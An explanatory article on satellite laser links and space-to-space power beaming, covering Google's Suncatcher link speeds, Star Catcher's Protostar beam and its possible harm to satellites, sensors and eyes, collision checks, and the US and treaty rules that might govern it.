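For its Suncatcher project, Google wants each link between satellites to carry about 10 terabits a second, 25 times the speed of one V3 laser. It plans to reach that speed by flying the satellites close together and using the kind of equipment used in data centers on the ground, which would send many slightly different wavelengths through the same telescope. With 24 wavelengths at 400 gigabits a second each, one link would carry 9.6 terabits a second.

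This equipment needs about 240 microwatts of light, more than 30 times what arrives in the 1-watt example. Shortening the link helps more than strengthening the laser, because halving a long distance quadruples the light received. The team calculates that 10-centimeter telescopes could support all 24 wavelengths at distances up to about 300 kilometers.

At much shorter distances, the beams stay narrow enough for several to run side by side. Four 5-centimeter telescopes can replace a single 10-centimeter one when the satellites are 1.25 kilometers apart, and sixteen 2.5-centimeter telescopes can replace it at 320 meters. If each of the sixteen carried 9.6 terabits a second, the total would be about 150 terabits a second.

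The team's example has 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, at an altitude of 650 kilometers. Neighbors would stay about 100 to 200 meters apart. The formation would change shape twice on every orbit, but neighbors would drift past each other at well under a meter a second, so the lasers would hardly have to aim ahead. The satellites would still have to avoid colliding for years.

Even this close together, the satellites couldn't power each other with their data lasers. Nearly all the light from a 5-watt laser would reach the neighboring satellite, but that is still less than 5 watts, and one AI chip can use hundreds.

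Google has tested the idea only on a laboratory bench, where off-the-shelf parts sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap. That is twice the speed of a V3 laser but well short of 10 terabits a second. The equipment also didn't have to follow a moving satellite. MVP, the Google satellite launched with Protostar, can't test a link because it has no partner in orbit. In November 2025, Google planned to launch two satellites by early 2027 to test laser links for shared computing, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025). Google now plans to launch a pair in 2027, and Antipov describes laser links between satellites as the project's next stage.

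## What could the beam harm, and which rules apply?

A power beam that swept across another satellite by accident would probably harm nothing except a camera facing the laser. A tightly focused beam that stayed on the satellite could ruin its solar panels in seconds. Star Catcher has described one safeguard, checking beforehand that the path to the client is clear. US agencies license a satellite's radio and review its plan for avoiding debris, but none of them clearly regulates a power laser in orbit.

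### What the beam could do to a satellite

A laser can be mild or destructive, depending on the width of its spot. The values in the table apply if a node puts its full planned output of 100 kilowatts into one beam. The last column gives the temperature of a thin, dark plate that absorbs 90 percent of the light, radiates from both faces and gets no sunlight.

| Width of the spot | Average intensity | Temperature of the plate |
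|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.9 suns | 57 °C |
| 5 m | 3.7 suns | 194 °C |
| 2 m | 23 suns | 465 °C |
| 1 m | 94 suns | 771 °C |

At an intensity of about one sun, the beam heats a satellite roughly as much as sunlight does. This heating is harmless in eclipse, but a plate already in full sunlight would warm from about 63 to 123 °C, which is too hot for most electronics. White or shiny surfaces would stay cooler, while a surface with insulation behind it would get hotter because it can radiate from only one face.

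Few satellites would survive long in a beam as intense as 23 suns. The resin in carbon-fiber structures weakens far below 660 °C, the melting point of aluminum, and within about 15 seconds a light solar panel would be hot enough to melt its solder. An ordinary panel on the intended client would overheat too, so a node would have to use a much wider or weaker beam to power it.

A satellite that only crosses the beam is in far less danger. At 7 kilometers a second, each point on it passes through a 2-meter spot in 0.3 milliseconds, which warms a panel by a few thousandths of a degree. The beam could do serious heat damage only if it followed the satellite.

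Cameras are easier to damage because their lenses concentrate the light. "One sun" is a misleading measure for them because a lens spreads the Sun's image over many pixels, while a laser hundreds of kilometers away looks like a point. If the same amount of light from each reached a perfect lens 2 centimeters wide, the laser's image would be about 8,000 times as intense as the Sun's.

Star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to work out their orientation from the stars, are the most exposed. They point outward, toward the altitude where the nodes would orbit, while Earth-observation cameras point down, away from the nodes. The client's own star trackers may be at greatest risk, because a beam spot wider than the panels could shine on the trackers for minutes. Many satellites carry two or more trackers that face different ways, so an operator could avoid nodes in any tracker's field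 of view.

According to *Focused on the Threat*, an article on laser weapons from the US Space Force's Space Systems Command, whether a sensor recovers from a laser depends on how long it is exposed and how close the laser is. Dazzling a sensor takes far less power than burning it. From 1,000 kilometers away, a 10-watt laser with a 10-centimeter telescope would look roughly 200,000 times as bright as Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky. If Protostar's laser is about that strong, it could briefly blind a star tracker at that distance but probably wouldn't damage it.

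### What could reach the ground

Light that misses a client at an altitude of 550 kilometers will usually continue toward Earth. The beam will miss Earth only if the node is more than about 1,900 kilometers from the client, which is close to the limit of the planned range. But Protostar's beam will run almost level to a cubesat in nearly the same orbit, so any light that misses the cubesat will go out into space.

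If a node 1,500 kilometers up fired straight down through a 1-meter telescope, the beam would light a patch of ground about 3 meters wide. While the node followed a client, the patch would move at more than 7 kilometers a second. It would cross a person in less than half a millisecond, and they would feel no warmth.

Eyes are more vulnerable because they focus near-infrared light but barely see it, so people wouldn't blink or look away. A 2.5-kilowatt beam, one client's share of a node's output, would deliver roughly the dose that common laser-safety limits allow for such a short exposure. A 100-kilowatt beam would deliver dozens of times as much. A beam stuck on one place would be even more dangerous, because the limit at 850 nanometers is only about 20 watts per square meter for exposures of ten seconds or more.

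A telescope makes the exposure worse by gathering more light. Astronomers have warned of this danger from Eärendil-1, a prototype satellite from the startup Reflect Orbital that would use a mirror to light places on the ground at night. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Warn That New Satellites Could Cause Eye Damage*, reports that it could blind amateur astronomers. Reflect Orbital replied that an observer would have to look straight at the satellite through a telescope more than 12 inches (30 centimeters) wide. That figure is for reflected sunlight, and a power laser could be dangerous through a smaller telescope.

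### Keeping the beam on its target

According to Ahmad, Star Catcher plans to check each beam's path against the orbits of other satellites before firing. Similar software already exists for lasers on the ground. AGI's *LaserCAT Uses* describes a tool that draws a safety cone around a beam and lists the satellites that will enter it.

A rough estimate shows how often a network would need this check. Suppose that 10,000 satellites, each 10 meters wide, are spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 kilometers up, and that a typical beam is 1,000 kilometers long:

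crossings per second = satellites per km³ × beam length × satellite width × speed

= (10,000 / 6.8×10¹¹) × 1,000 × 0.01 × 8 = 1.2×10⁻⁶

That is one crossing every ten days for each beam, but 200 nodes with 40 beams each would have a crossing about every two minutes. A million satellites would raise that rate a hundredfold. A study by She (2018) found a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 for missions that would use a powerful laser to propel spacecraft. Low Earth orbit was much emptier then, and those missions would not have kept thousands of beams running all day.

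Pausing the beams to avoid the crossings should lose little energy. With a safety cone averaging 1 kilometer across, each beam would have to pause for roughly a tenth of a second about every two and a half hours. But this works only if the node has position data for every object, and some military satellites have secret orbits. The data may also become more expensive. SatNews' *Orbital Tolls?* (2026) reports that the US government is starting to charge commercial operators for safety data that it used to provide free.

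If the node loses its target while firing, checking the path beforehand can't help, and the node has to shut off the laser quickly. Even a perfect system would react a few milliseconds late, because light from the client takes time to arrive. Other developers have built automatic protection on the ground. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory describes one power-beaming demonstration in which safety systems let everyone in the room go without goggles, although a typical half-watt laser calls for them. PowerLight Technologies, another power-beaming company, advertises electronic interlocks that stop its beam. Star Catcher doesn't seem to have published how its laser would shut off. Protostar could test the shutoff by deliberately losing track of the cubesat and measuring how soon the cubesat's panel stops receiving light.

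Limiting how tightly the beam can focus would reduce the harm from any failure, but reaching distant clients requires tight focus. A telescope that makes a 2-meter spot at 1,000 kilometers can make a 20-centimeter spot at 100 kilometers, where even 2.5 kilowatts would average more than 50 times the intensity of sunlight. Software could keep the beam wider at short range, but an attacker or a fault might override it. Smaller telescopes would be a more dependable limit, though they would waste more light at long range. Dividing the power among many telescopes helps only if the node can't aim several of them at the same place.

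An attacker who took over a node could aim its beam, so the operator would have to encrypt commands and verify who sent them. A separate computer on the node could also block the beam from any target not on an approved list. New Space Economy lists resistance to cyberattack, beam pointing and optical safety among the things defense customers would examine. Star Catcher has not described a focus limit or how it would protect its commands.

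### Who regulates a laser in orbit?

The US military's Laser Clearinghouse does the kind of check that Star Catcher needs. In *Laser tagged*, Volio describes a small team that registers lasers and schedules their use to keep them from accidentally illuminating satellites. U.S. Space Command's *Laser Clearinghouse Reports Handbook* (2022) places the office at Vandenberg, the base Protostar launched from. The office can handle lasers in orbit, since its *LCH Laser Registration Form* (2025) includes "Space" as a type of platform and has a field for a satellite's orbit.

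Private operators don't appear to have a general legal duty to use the Clearinghouse. The National Science Foundation requires US observatories to follow the military's laser policy, according to NOIRLab, which runs several of them. A military contract could impose the same duty on Star Catcher. PowerLight says the Clearinghouse validated its procedures, so a private company can work with the office. Star Catcher doesn't seem to have said whether it registered Protostar's laser.

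The FCC's authority covers radio. *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (New Space Economy, 2026) explains that the agency can review a laser satellite's radio equipment even when the laser falls outside the radio spectrum. Protostar needs radio to receive commands and send back measurements. Its license seems hard to find, so it isn't clear which type Star Catcher obtained. It may be an experimental license, which the FCC says requires an international filing and a debris plan. For experiments of six months or less, a company can apply for temporary authority instead.

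Reflect Orbital's mirror is the closest precedent for how the FCC might treat a power beam. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), issued on July 9, licensed the satellite's radio for two years and approved its debris plan. The FCC found it had no authority over the reflected light, including the risks to astronomy and eyesight. More than 1,800 people wrote to the agency about the application. The International Astronomical Union wanted Reflect Orbital to publish a pointing schedule and keep the beam at least 160 kilometers from observatories, but the FCC declined to impose those conditions.

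The same reasoning would probably leave a power laser outside the FCC's control. The law behind the order covers the "transmission of energy" by radio, so a company that beamed power by microwave would need a license for the beam itself. Reflect Orbital's license does, however, require the company to keep the promises in its application, such as coordinating with NASA to protect astronomy. If Star Catcher promised the FCC that it would check every path before firing, a similar condition could make that promise binding.

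International radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, the upper limit in the International Telecommunication Union's definition of radio waves. An 850-nanometer laser has a frequency of about 353,000 gigahertz, so countries don't coordinate laser beams through the union as they do radio frequencies.

The Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads before a US launch for risks to public safety and national security, but it doesn't supervise satellites in orbit. The Commerce Department has proposed filling such gaps with a voluntary process, described in SpaceNexus' *Commerce Department Space Certification*, in which a company with a new kind of space activity could apply to one department for authorization. This would give Star Catcher a clearer route to approval, but a less careful operator could ignore the process.

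The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still requires the United States to authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and to act with "due regard" for other countries' interests. If the United States has reason to believe that an activity could cause harmful interference, it must consult the countries affected before going ahead. The treaty sets no limit on beam strength.

The Liability Convention of 1972 covers compensation between countries. A launching country must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. For damage to another country's satellite, it must pay only if it or the people it is responsible for were at fault. A claimant would have to show that a particular laser damaged its sensor, and a star tracker that recovered after a few seconds might not count as damaged. The convention doesn't cover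 damage to the launching country's own citizens, so if Star Catcher damaged a SpaceX satellite, the two companies would have to settle it under US law.

### Military customers and the weapon question

Star Catcher has sought military business since its early days. In February 2025 it announced its first Air Force research contract. *Star Catcher Awarded AFWERX SBIR Phase 1 to Advance Space-to-Space Power Beaming* (2025), the announcement as reproduced by TalkSatellite, cites threats from China and Russia as a reason that military satellites need more power. A second contract, for $1.25 million, followed that December. According to Ahmad, the company also wants the government to make it easier for military commanders to buy power as a service.

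John Raymond, the retired general who first led the US Space Force, joined the board in May 2026. He is also a senior managing director at Cerberus, whose venture arm invested in the company. In the announcement reported by Ex Terra, he argued that a shortage of power limits surveillance, communications and maneuvering. These are uses for electricity, and the company's published plans do not describe the beam as a weapon. A Pentagon energy program has also picked another company, Katalyst Space, to demonstrate sending power from space to remote locations, according to Jewett (2026), in *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*.

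Another country might still worry that a node could be used as a weapon, because a node that can follow a client from its orbital data alone could probably also follow a satellite whose owner had not asked for power. Space Systems Command warns of a hostile craft that moves from one satellite to the next and damages their sensors, and a node switching between clients might look much the same from a distance. There seems to be little public analysis of whether outsiders could tell a power beam between satellites from a weapon.

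A country also seems unlikely to build such a network as a weapon, because two hundred large satellites in known orbits would be expensive and easy to attack, and militaries can already dazzle satellites with lasers on the ground. In the Reflect Orbital case, the FCC dismissed claims that someone could misuse the mirror as a weapon, because the people who made those claims offered no evidence. But a mirror that spreads sunlight over kilometers can't concentrate light on another satellite as a power laser could.

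Supporters of sending solar power to Earth often answer the weapon question by citing the beam's low intensity. Space Energy Initiative's *Safety and Environmental* promises a maximum below 250 watts per square meter and rules out converting the beam into a weapon. Star Catcher can't give the same answer because its ground tests, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, put up to ten suns on solar panels, which is more than 50 times that limit. It could still reassure other countries by using telescopes too small to focus the beam tightly and by letting independent experts inspect a node before launch.

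Publishing the time and target of each beam would help too, because other countries could use their own sensors to check that a node was doing what its operator had announced. A satellite operator whose star tracker suddenly went blind could also use the schedule to quickly tell an accident from an attack. Commercial clients might accept this, but military clients probably wouldn't, because a public schedule would reveal which of their satellites needed extra power and when. Leaving those satellites out would make the schedule much less reassuring.
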